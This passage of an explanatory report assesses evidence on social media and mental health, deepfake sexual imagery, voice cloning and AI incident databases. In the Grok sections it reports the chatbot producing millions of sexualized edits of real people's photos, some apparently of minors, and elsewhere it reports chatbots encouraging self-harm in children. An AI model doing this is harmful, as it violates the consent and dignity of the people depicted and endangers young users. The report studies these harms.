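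Müller and Schwarz claim only that Facebook helped turn existing hatred into violence, not that it created the hatred. In a 2020 revision, they added that right-wing posts contained narrower and more loaded material than news reports did. The German parliament passed a law on online hate speech in June 2017, a few months after the period the study covered.

### Paying people to log off

To measure how Facebook affects its users, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid some of them to deactivate it for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Participants' well-being improved, and they spent more time with family and friends, but also more time watching television alone. They also knew less about the news and held less polarized political views.

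In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid a random 27 percent $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the presidential election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. Everyone then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

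Leaving Facebook improved this measure by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Either change would move the middle user from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. The average gain was equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes." The Facebook gain was about 22 percent of what an average psychological treatment achieves, and the Instagram gain was about 15 percent. The Instagram result was not statistically significant by the researchers' own standard after they adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. Allcott and colleagues reported the same averages when a journal published the study in November 2026.

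Phone records from some participants help explain why the gains were small. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only about nine fewer on their phones, and those who left Instagram moved all their Instagram time to other apps. The experiment therefore compares Facebook or Instagram with whatever people used instead, often another platform, and provides little evidence about life without social media.

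Less than 1 percent of the people Meta invited completed the experiment. Those who enjoyed the platform most, or found it hardest to leave, may have refused the money. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, but the independent academics, whom the company did not pay, had the final say over the analysis and text.

Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports on four experiments with more than 870 young adults, some of whom were told to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Their mental health did not improve, but the vast majority exceeded their limit. In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, only 15 to 20 percent of the paid group used the platform on a given day. The four newer experiments are therefore a good test of advising people to use social media less, but they provide only weak evidence about the effects of actually doing so.

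Researchers have begun to apply the same design to AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment with 625 people, some of whom earned $80 for giving up AI tools. Those who did became less lonely. The researchers chose the sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3, five times the average gain from leaving Facebook, so a study of this size could easily miss effects as small as those in the 2020 experiment.

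### The dispute over teenagers

The mental health of American teenagers has deteriorated since about 2012, with more self-harm and reported depression. Suicides began to rise earlier, around 2008. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause, along with overprotective parenting and too little play. Critics of this view cite work by researchers including the psychologists Amy Orben, Andrew Przybylski and Candice Odgers. Orben and Przybylski found only small average associations between use and well-being, and the critics argue that a main cause of such a steep decline should have a much larger effect.

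*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) explains why the small effects in trials don't settle whether social media is harmful. Felton, a postdoctoral researcher who discussed the project with members of Haidt's lab, notes that the trials mostly measure the effect of quitting, whereas Haidt's claim is about joining. A girl who has spent two years comparing herself with influencers may keep the habit after she closes her account. The trials also last weeks, while teenagers use social media for years.

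Felton emphasizes scale most. When one teenager quits, her classmates are still online. She may miss their plans, hear about the same posts at school and be affected by friends who have become depressed. Parents and schools have also adapted to everyone having an account. A trial that removes one person from the platform leaves all of this in place, so it could find almost no benefit even if the arrival of social media had done great harm.

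The college study partly tests this argument. About 85 percent of students joined Facebook once it reached their college, so the estimate includes the effects students had on one another. If those effects were very large, Facebook's arrival should have harmed students much more than quitting alone helps them. The effect on severe depression was 0.07 standard deviations, close to the 0.09 for feeling depressed in the 2018 experiment. This counts somewhat against Felton's argument, though college students in 2005 differ from 13-year-olds with smartphones. Felton also doesn't endorse Haidt's whole explanation, and notes that economic conditions have plausibly harmed teenagers too.

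Much of the remaining evidence is correlational. *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026), an opinionated article on the technology news site Techdirt, cites two large studies against Haidt. In *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health*, Ferguson (2026) writes that time on social media predicts almost nothing about young people's mental health once researchers account for personality, family and school. He also thinks recent jury verdicts against the platforms lack good scientific support. By contrast, *Reducing Social Media Use May Help Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (Shroff, 2026) summarizes research in which students who used social media several times a day had a higher risk of sadness and hopelessness.

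Correlations like these are weak evidence for either side. Unhappy teenagers may go online more, which would exaggerate the harm, while controlling for family life could remove part of a real effect if social media strains families. Allcott and colleagues compared the usual non-experimental methods with their own experiment and found that the methods erred in unpredictable directions.

Two rough calculations suggest how much of the rise in distress the platforms might explain. Braghieri and his colleagues calculated that Facebook's arrival could account for about 24 percent of the increase in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019, assuming its effect stayed the same and did not accumulate. In the 2020 experiment, the effect of leaving Instagram on people aged 18 to 24 was about 17 percent as large as the worsening in that age group's distress between 2008 and 2022.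 The second figure only compares the sizes of the two changes, because one person quitting for five weeks is very different from a whole generation joining. On this evidence, the platforms probably contributed to the rise in distress among young adults. Neither calculation covers anyone younger than college age, so they leave the platforms' share of the rise among teenagers unknown.

A better test would randomly assign whole schools or towns to go without social media, as Felton recommends for such questions. The age limits that some governments have introduced could provide a similar natural experiment.

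### What an average can hide

A small average effect can mean that a platform harms everyone slightly or that it harms a few people badly. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, a platform raises the distress of 40 by 10 points each on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, which could be the difference between coping and needing treatment. It lowers the distress of another 400 by one point each, because they enjoy talking to friends, and does not affect the other 560. The harm and the benefit each total 400 points, so the average effect is zero.

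Without the benefit to the 400, the average decline would be 0.4 points, or 0.04 standard deviations, about the size of the Instagram result. But the average would be the same if all 1,000 teenagers got worse by 0.4 points, which hardly any of them would notice. Researchers can tell these two cases apart by comparing how many people reach severe distress, or by estimating the effect separately for different groups.

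The college study supports the first reading to some extent. The share of students who reported severe depression at least once in the past year rose by about 3 percentage points. Results for separate groups are less consistent:

| | Facebook's arrival at colleges | Paid deactivation in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Harm possibly larger for women | Instagram: clear gain only for women aged 18 to 24 (0.111) |
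| Age | Harm smaller for younger students and first-years | Facebook: gain larger for people over 35 |
| Prior vulnerability | Harm larger for students whose age, sex and similar traits predicted mental illness | No clear difference by mood at the start |
| Money and education | Harm larger for students with credit card debt; no clear difference for those with part-time jobs | Gain possibly larger for people without a college degree |

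The result for young women on Instagram matches a common public worry, and at 0.111 standard deviations it is more than twice the average. However, the researchers did not plan these comparisons in advance, and the differences among the four age and sex groups could be due to chance. The evidence on income is weaker still, because credit card debt and education are only rough signs of income.

In the college study, the students most vulnerable to mental illness had the clearest rise in use of services for depression, including therapy and medication. *Less social media usage is associated with improved internalizing symptoms* (Xiao, 2026) similarly reports that, among young adults who used social media heavily and already had problems such as anxiety or depression, those who cut down tended to improve. However, they may have cut down because they were already feeling better.

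Political voice varies among these groups. Young women and students in debt can vote, but teenagers under 18 cannot. The largest trial, the 2020 experiment, also excluded these teenagers, although they are at the center of the public argument. Many legislators still took up their cause before the evidence was settled, as Wilson's account of sympathetic victims would predict.

### Does harm follow exposure?

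Some evidence fits the rival explanation that harm simply increases with exposure. In a study of 15-year-olds in 47 countries from the 2026 World Happiness Report, those who spent more than seven hours a day on social media had much lower well-being than those who spent less than one (reported in Deseret News, 2026). The college study also found that harm grew with each semester of access.

The 2020 experiment gives less support to this explanation. The gains from leaving did not differ detectably between people with above-average and below-average use. Young women's larger gain from leaving Instagram remained after the researchers accounted for prior use. Since everyone in the sample spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform, the experiment may have missed differences between light and moderate users.

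Students with credit card debt and students living off campus suffered more after Facebook arrived, even though everyone at their college got access at the same time. This suggests that students' circumstances matter as well as access. But students living off campus may simply have spent longer on the site, and the survey can't rule this out because it did not ask about Facebook use.

The refugees in Germany are the clearest exception. Their risk depended on how many of their neighbors used a far-right party's page, not on their own use. Most were recent arrivals who could not vote in Germany. They also suffered more severe harm than a slight fall in average mood. This fits the prediction that people with little political voice bear more of the harm, but it is one case, and hostility to refugees existed before Facebook.

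### What these comparisons leave out

A deactivation experiment can only recruit users, so it misses harm to non-users, such as a classmate without an account who never hears about a party. The college study includes students who did not join Facebook, but it cannot separate their results from those of students who did. Its authors think non-users are unlikely to account for most of the harm, because there were so few of them that the effect on each would have to be implausibly large.

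The comparisons also miss any harm that falls on everyone equally. Müller and Schwarz removed changes that affected all of Germany in a given week, so that national news would not distort their results. If hateful posts had increased attacks by the same amount in every town, their method would have removed that effect too.

A related problem is that people may use a platform only because others do. In a sample of American college students described in the World Happiness Report, most wished that social media platforms did not exist. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses such cases in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (2026). Such a student might lose friends by leaving on her own and still be better off if everyone left. An experiment that pays only her to leave would find that the platform is good for her.

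Most of these estimates come from rich countries. *Deactivation Experiment*, a page from CSMaP, a research center at New York University, describes a plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries reduce their social media use for two weeks, to see whether the effects vary with a country's income, inequality and democracy. The pilot had 894 participants in three countries.

Even that experiment could not measure the kind of violence Müller and Schwarz studied. Their work depended on records of each incident and its location, kept by a German foundation and a refugee charity. Nearly half of these records came from the federal government's answers to an opposition party's questions. A government that takes part in the attacks, as Myanmar's did, is unlikely to supply such records.

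## Synthetic images and voices: victim surveys and image counts

No country keeps a complete record of fake sexual images, and many of the people in them never learn that the images exist. Researchers count the images they can find in public or ask people whether anyone has made such an image of them. Most of the people in the counted images are women, but in the largest survey of adults, more men than women said that someone had made one of them.

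### From face-swapping to a one-line request

According to *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), the word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user of that name who, in late 2017, posted pornographic videos with the faces of female celebrities stitched onto the performers. Two years later Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that tracked such videos, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in an early census, *The State of Deepfakes*. Of these, 96 percent were non-consensual pornography, and the people in those were all women.

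Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) explain in *From Celebrities to Anyone* that few people at that time could use the face-swapping programs well, and that celebrities were the easiest targets. Newer image generators then removed most of the difficulty. A user could adapt one to a particular person with about 20 photographs, and commercial "nudify" websites soon needed only one photograph and a click. Free video software can now turn a single picture into a clip a few seconds long.

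Cui and her colleagues collected 24,105 synthetic sexual images and videos from a message board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, over 41 days in early 2026. About 56 percent showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier research. Some of the difference arises because much of the earlier work focused on MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrity targets, while 4chan has no such rule. The 4chan researchers also used software to identify celebrities, and it was about 88 percent accurate in a test on 100 images. Still, requests for pictures of ordinary people outnumbered requests for celebrities nearly three to one, and a census of MrDeepFakes could not have found them.

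Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shortened the process further. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps that used to be separate: finding a tool, getting a photograph of the target, making the fake in private and posting it. On X, the social media platform xAI also owns, a user could reply to someone's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same public thread.

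### Three counts of Grok's images

On December 31, 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. In the next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many. X limited the feature to paying users around January 9 and announced a few days later that Grok would stop putting real people in revealing clothing.

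Three groups examined images made by Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The Times ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by eye. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a European research group, used a Google model to describe 20,000 images and checked 100 of them by hand (Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*).

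| Count | Dates | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH, from Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* | December 29 to January 9 | People in sexual poses, underwear, swimwear or similar, or with sexual fluids | 65% of images |
| The Times, from Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics, from Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | 53%, of whom 81% looked like women |

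These results agree more closely than they appear to. Multiplying Bouchaud's 53 percent by 81 percent gives 43 percent of all images showing women in minimal clothing, close to the Times figure of 41 percent. The CCDH percentage is higher at least partly because its definition included men and sexual poses. All three counts used software to sort the images, so an error common to such programs could affect every figure.

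### Working out the three million

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the numbers behind the CCDH estimate. The AI tool classed 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images, or 65 percent, as sexualized. Grok made about 4.6 million images in the period, so the estimate is about 3 million sexualized images.

A random sample of 20,000 can estimate such a percentage very closely. The standard formula gives a margin of about 0.7 percentage points either way, so the estimate would run from roughly 2.97 to 3.03 million if sampling were the only source of error. The number for children is much less exact because it comes from 101 images, each of which stands for about 231 in the full set. Chance alone could easily have put 80 or 120 in the sample, so the total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

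Labeling errors could be larger than any of this. If the tool caught every sexualized image but also wrongly flagged 15 percent of the others, the true share of sexualized images would be about 59 percent and the total about 2.7 million, a change nine times the size of the sampling error. If the software also wrongly flagged one picture in 400 as a sexualized child, and no one checked the flagged pictures, 50 of the 101 images of children would be errors.

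Bouchaud checked the images of young people in his sample of 20,000 by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing. That is 0.15 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for the CCDH. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because his sample mostly predates the surge and age is hard to judge from a picture. At his rate, 4.6 million images would still include about 7,000 of this kind.

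The largest doubt is whether the images show real people who had not consented. The CCDH did not look at the requests, so, as Engadget notes, it could not separate altered photographs from images that Grok had generated from a written description. The CCDH therefore counted a picture of an invented woman on a beach the same way as a stranger's holiday photograph with the clothes removed. Some people also asked for images of themselves. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, nonetheless calls all 3 million non-consensual, which the CCDH had not established.

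In Bouchaud's sample of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, nearly all were replies, and 97.5 percent of the replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. This is limited evidence on consent, because the replies included ordinary questions as well as requests for images, and the original post may have shown a celebrity or a cartoon. But a large share of the edits probably used somebody else's photograph. Even if only one in ten of the 3 million images showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days. MrDeepFakes held about 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, although those were far more explicit than a bikini picture.

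Counts that use stricter definitions are much lower. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, saw roughly one non-consensual sexualized image a minute on December 31 in the stream it was watching. The CCDH estimate works out to about 190 a minute. Copyleaks called its figure conservative, and its stream may have included only some of the images Grok posted.

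### What remained after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues tried to measure consent more directly. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, 2026, and examined the 50,041 in which Grok had made an image they could still open. They counted a case only if a user had explicitly asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had supplied it. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05 percent of the conversations examined. In 57 cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and leaving those out lowers the share to 2.94 percent.

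The model was wrong in about 42 percent of the cases it flagged, although it wrongly flagged only 1,117 of roughly 48,500 harmless conversations, or 2.3 percent. As in police face searches, a small error rate can make a large share of the flags wrong when nearly all the material is harmless. The same error rate would hardly matter for an estimate of 65 percent.

Comparing the 3 percent with the 65 percent does not show how well X's restrictions worked, because the two figures rest on definitions that are too different. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives a fairer comparison. In late December, around half of Grok's images showed people in minimal clothing, and by January 13 and 14 fewer than one in ten did. The restrictions on X did not cover Grok's own app and website, which continued to produce sexual images.

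The remaining 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases. Of the people in the pictures, 81 percent looked like women. The researchers' model classified 23 percent as private individuals and 5 percent as politicians, but it often confused private individuals with online creators, so the 23 percent figure is rough. The people depicted included powerful and famous people, with Donald Trump appearing in 20 conversations and the actress Sydney Sweeney and the singer Billie Eilish in 28 each.

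X had refused a data request the team made under European law, so the researchers used ten accounts to collect what any visitor could see. They could not count deleted posts or images that users made in private. X also refused data to AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that was studying advertisements for nudify tools on the platform. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the group reported a post offering to show users their neighbors without clothes, and that X found no violation of its policies.

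### What people say has happened to them

Counts of public images miss the ones that people keep on their own computers or pass around a school, but surveys can detect some of those. In May and June 2023, the polling company YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults for Umbach and colleagues in Australia, Mexico, South Korea, the United States and six European countries.

Respondents first said whether, since they turned 18, anyone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way, or had shared or threatened to share such an image. Those who said yes then said whether it was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake. The survey found that 2.2 percent reported that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake video of them, and 1.2 percent said that someone had made one. In a second paper on the same survey, *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*,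 Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) used only the broad opening question about altered images and got 8.0 percent.

| Survey | Who answered | What had happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues, deepfake videos | Adults in ten countries | Someone made, shared or threatened to share one, since age 18 | 2.2% |
| Umbach and colleagues, altered images | The same adults | Someone made one by any method, since age 18 | 8.0% |
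| UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) | Internet users aged 12 to 17 in 11 countries | Someone turned their image into a sexually explicit deepfake, in the past year | Up to 4% |
| Thorn, a US child safety nonprofit (2025) | 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 | Someone made a deepfake nude of them | About 6% |

The 8.0 and 1.2 percent figures for images of the same adults differ mostly because of wording. The 8.0 percent includes still pictures and crude edits made with ordinary photo software, while the 1.2 percent covers only videos that the victim recognized as deepfakes. Fewer than three in ten respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography. Both figures predate Grok's ability to edit photographs on X, so they are probably low for 2026.

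UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimates that at least 1.2 million children in the 11 countries studied were victims within a year. UNICEF, Interpol and the campaign group ECPAT surveyed about 1,000 children per country and scaled up the results using population and internet-use data. "Up to 4 percent" means that about 40 of the 1,000 children said yes in the worst-affected countries. With so few cases, the true rate in any one of these countries could be 3 or 5 percent, and the highest results are more likely to have been raised by chance. The survey covered only children who use the internet, although a classmate can alter a photograph of a child who does not.

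Police records contain hardly any of these cases. South Korean police registered 527 victims of sexual deepfakes from 2021 to 2023, about 60 percent of them teenagers. In the ten-country survey, 3.1 percent of South Korean adults reported some experience of this kind since turning 18, which would be more than a million people, over a thousand times the police count. The survey figure includes threats and covers more years, but these differences cannot explain so large a gap.

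Some of the gap may be survey error. When an experience is rare, a few careless answers distort the result badly. If one respondent in a hundred ticked the wrong box, a true rate of 1.2 percent would look like 2.2 percent. The polling company screened out bots and people who rushed, which should have removed some of these errors. The rest of the gap presumably comes from people who never went to the police. Among adults who had suffered any kind of sexual image abuse, including the sharing of genuine pictures, 31 percent had told nobody.

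### Why men report more of it

In the ten-country survey, 9.4 percent of men and 6.6 percent of women said that someone had made an altered sexual image of them. For deepfake videos, the figures were 1.6 percent for men and 0.7 percent for women. These results are hard to reconcile with the image counts, which suggest that the harm falls almost entirely on women.

An image count includes every picture, so a woman whom strangers target fifty times appears fifty times, while a victim survey counts her once. Surveys also include private jokes among friends and attempts at blackmail, which would not appear on a public website. One Australian man described his experience of image abuse as soldiers having a laugh. Men were more likely to call their experience funny or flattering, and women were about 1.7 times as likely as men to report damage to their mental health. These answers cover all forms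 of image abuse, so they are only indirect evidence of how people react to synthetic images.

Women may also be less likely than men to know that such images of them exist. Strangers can alter a photograph from a public profile and never contact the person in it. A Danish respondent worried that she might have "become a victim yourself without knowing it." The roughly 80 women in the Minnesota case would have answered no in a survey until someone told them about the images. It is hard to say how much this affects the comparison, since men can also be unaware of such images.

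Sex is a poor stand-in for political voice. Younger adults and people who identified as LGBTQ+ reported more image abuse of all kinds, with 38.5 percent of LGBTQ+ respondents reporting it, compared with 20.5 percent of others. This fits the prediction that people with less political voice suffer more, though the pattern for genuine images may not hold for synthetic ones. Umbach and her colleagues also avoided countries where answering could put respondents in danger, and women in those countries may have the least protection of anyone.

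### Cloned voices

Software can also copy a person's voice from a recording. In December 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were using cloned voices to pose as relatives who needed money immediately for an emergency, and it advised families to agree on a secret word.

The FBI's figures do not show how old the victims of these calls are. Americans aged 60 and over filed about 147,000 complaints of internet crime with the FBI in 2024 and reported losing $4.9 billion, 29 percent of the $16.6 billion reported by all ages. They make up about a quarter of the population. But these totals cover every kind of online fraud, including fake investments, which cost victims far more than callers posing as grandchildren. Victims who never realize that a voice was synthetic also will not mention it in their complaints.

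If older people turn out to be the main victims, that would be evidence against the idea that harm falls mainly on people with little political voice. Older Americans vote at high rates, and AARP, one of the country's largest membership organizations, lobbies on their behalf. Criminals may target them because they have savings, or because a frightened grandparent acts quickly. The loss figures don't show whether these victims get their money back faster than others.

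### Elections, as forecast and as found

Early public warnings about deepfakes focused on elections. The first US federal law on deepfakes, passed in 2019, dealt with foreign powers using them to influence voters and set up a competition to improve detection, as Umbach and her colleagues note. The Deeptrace census found that same year that 96 percent of deepfake videos online were pornographic. By mid-2023 four US states had made deepfake pornography a crime, but most of the ten countries in the survey had no legal protection against synthetic sexual images.

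Reporters did cover the sexual images. In *Politics and Porn*, Gosse and Burkell (2020) found that news articles treated deepfakes as a problem in four ways: as too easy to make, as a source of false beliefs, as a threat to politics and as non-consensual sexual content. Much of the later publicity was about celebrities, as with the fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024. Cui and colleagues think researchers overlooked ordinary victims because their images were scattered, spread less widely and attracted little public attention.

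The 2024 elections produced fewer deceptive deepfakes than many had feared. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), computer scientists at Princeton, looked at 78 political deepfakes that the magazine WIRED collected from elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, used synthetic presenters to protect themselves from the government. They also argued that most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. A collection built from news reports will miss private messages and cannot show how many voters changed their minds, so it is better evidence that use was modest than that deepfakes had no effect.

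In one serious case, in January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. Less than three weeks later the Federal Communications Commission declared that the law on automated calls covered AI voices, and it eventually fined the consultant responsible $6 million. The commission could act quickly largely because it only had to interpret an existing statute, whereas the women in the Minnesota case had no statute that could be interpreted to cover them.

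Judged by the number of known victims, synthetic sexual images deserved more attention than elections in 2019 and did not get it, at least from Congress. Someone most concerned with the worst possible outcome could defend those priorities, since one convincing fake just before a close vote could affect a whole country. The warnings about election fakes may also have done some good by making campaigns and platforms more careful. Umbach's respondents thought that paying for a deepfake of an ordinary person deserved punishment almost exactly as much as paying for one of a celebrity.

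Grok drew attention much faster. French authorities opened an investigation on January 2, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked the chatbot by January 12, and Britain's communications regulator began an inquiry the same day. The Grok case had what James Q. Wilson thought reformers needed, a single company to blame and victims who included children. On the 4chan board, most of the targets were private people and anonymous users made the images with free software, so there was no company to investigate. Grok's users had also made undressed images of politicians. The CCDH sample included Kamala Harris and Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, who was shown in a bikini.

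## Incident databases: who appears as the harmed party

Press coverage alerted regulators to Grok's images within days. Incident databases also rely on press coverage to collect reports of harm from every kind of AI, including car crashes, hiring software, chatbots and fake nudes. Most entries describe who was harmed, so researchers have counted them to learn which groups are affected. What we can conclude from these counts depends on how harms get into the databases.

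### Three ways to compile a list of harms

According to the history page of the AI Incident Database, researchers gathered an early set of its incidents by searching Google for keywords and reading the relevant links on the first three pages of results. Today anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) ask editors to check that the source describes a specific event, that someone suffered harm or narrowly escaped it, and that the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without the AI system. Editors record what sources allege and do not rule on every claim. They label harmed people by group, such as "elderly scam victims," and add a name only when it helps readers understand the event.

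The AIAAIC repository covers "AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies." It started in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The public can also submit cases through the form *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, where AIAAIC asks especially for cases of demonstrable harm or of secrecy that led to a backlash.

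The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies on software instead of submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could have) and events that are neither. About 1,000 events a day yield roughly 10 to 30 incidents or hazards. Another model reads three articles about each incident or hazard and lists the people affected. The system gathers articles about an event for only four days, so it may record later coverage as a new incident.

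*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218, though the OECD figure includes many duplicates. The researchers searched the OECD monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 entries. Only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

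### Who was harmed in 962 incidents

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, sorted all 962 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025 by who was harmed. They used eight labels and could give an incident more than one. These three were the most common:

| Label | Who it covers | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | People harmed in ordinary civic life that they cannot opt out of, such as walking down a street or crossing a border | 39% |
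| Users | People harmed by AI software or a device they were using | 35% |
| Vulnerable individuals | People harmed because of a protected characteristic, such as race, or because they were poor, old or young | 34% |

The other five labels covered famous people, employees, organizations, nature, and "participants," who encountered an AI system while doing something else, such as applying for a job. The three shares in the table add up to 108 percent, so some incidents must have more than one of these labels. For instance, a pupil harmed by a school's AI system counts as vulnerable because of their age and as a member of the public because children have to go to school.

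The size of the public category supports one part of the claim about cost bearers, which is that many of them never chose the technology. The 34 percent for vulnerable people is harder to interpret, because vulnerable people do not always lack a political voice. Older people whom scammers target, for instance, are included but are well represented politically. The label also depends on what reporters wrote. If a poor man lost a benefit because of an algorithm and the article did not mention his poverty, the researchers might well have labeled him only as a member of the public.

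### Who gets an answer

Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response to an incident. They wanted official statements from the companies and agencies responsible, but Richards and colleagues found only five among the 163 tagged reports. Most of the others contained reactions from victims, legislators and other people, or comments that reporters had obtained from a company. The tags therefore measure public reaction better than they measure accountability.

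The researchers found tentative evidence that organizations get more substantial responses than individuals do. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages in 2016, but it opened a formal inquiry within a month when one of its products harmed an organization. This comparison rests on very few cases, and the two incidents differed in more than who was harmed. Law also seems to matter. Seven of the incidents that received a response involved a company's own system harming its users, and in three of them the authorities held the company to account, for example under existing trade or data laws.

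Incidents were more likely to draw a response when nobody knew who had built or used the system. These incidents were 9.4 percent of the database but 29 percent of those with responses. About 80 percent of them involved deepfakes, and they drew the strongest calls for new laws. Incidents in which the same organization had built and used the system were 45 percent of the database but only 33 percent of those with responses.

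The clearest example is a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where students shared fake nude images of their classmates in 2023. Police recovered no images, which made the perpetrators hard to trace. Parents organized meetings, and a 14-year-old victim and her mother lobbied in Washington. New Jersey promised a law against such images, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill. This suggests a sympathetic victim can be enough to start a reform even when there is no company to blame. However, this incident accounts for 21 of the 163 tagged reports, so the pattern depends heavily on a single group of determined families.

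In some incidents, a government harmed the public with a system that someone else had built. Some of these harms were severe, including wrongful arrests, but only one response is tagged, and it concerned Detroit's changes to police face searches. This fits the prediction that people with little political voice get less redress, but a missing tag may only mean that no one submitted an article about the response.

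### Incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) collects 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or credibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two researchers coded each incident for the main harm to the individual child and the main failure behind it.

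Harm to a child's dignity or identity was the largest category, with 475 incidents. Of these, 447 involved sexual images or sexual exploitation, a third of all incidents in the data. Psychological harm came next with 409, including 79 cases of compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. Another 135 incidents restricted a child's freedom. At a school near Baltimore, for example, a weapons detection system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student.

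The researchers did not count chatbot incidents separately. The closest category covers cases where people relied too heavily on a system or its human-like design misled them. It contains 146 incidents, 49 of which caused mainly psychological harm. In one, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single message breaks a safety rule, so a test that checks one reply at a time could miss the danger. The true number of chatbot incidents is probably higher than 146, because the researchers put some in other categories. For instance, they classed Snapchat's chatbot, which discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, as a violation of social norms.

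The two coders' agreement was 0.67 on the type of failure and 0.73 on the type of harm, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.8 for firm conclusions. The sample also has no accounts from children themselves, because a journalist, lawyer, regulator or company described every incident. The adults who act for children also decide which of the children's injuries become public. A sexual image that circulates at school usually leads to a complaint, while slowly growing dependence on a chatbot may never lead to one.

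### Race, gender and age

In *AI for All*, Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2024) looked for incidents connected with personal characteristics such as race or religion. They found 189 of these among the 551 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 144 among the first 310 in AIAAIC. An incident could involve several characteristics.

| Characteristic | AI Incident Database (551 incidents) | AIAAIC (310 incidents) |
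|---|---|---|
| Race | 78 (14%) | 62 (20%) |
| Gender | 60 (11%) | 36 (12%) |
| Age | 24 (4%) | 40 (13%) |
| Social and economic status | 20 (4%) | 26 (8%) |
| Geographic location | 21 (4%) | 23 (7%) |

Race came first in both. An earlier coding of the AI Incident Database, reported in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, also put race ahead of sex among harms that fell unevenly on different groups. These results do not independently confirm each other, because the databases draw on much of the same news.

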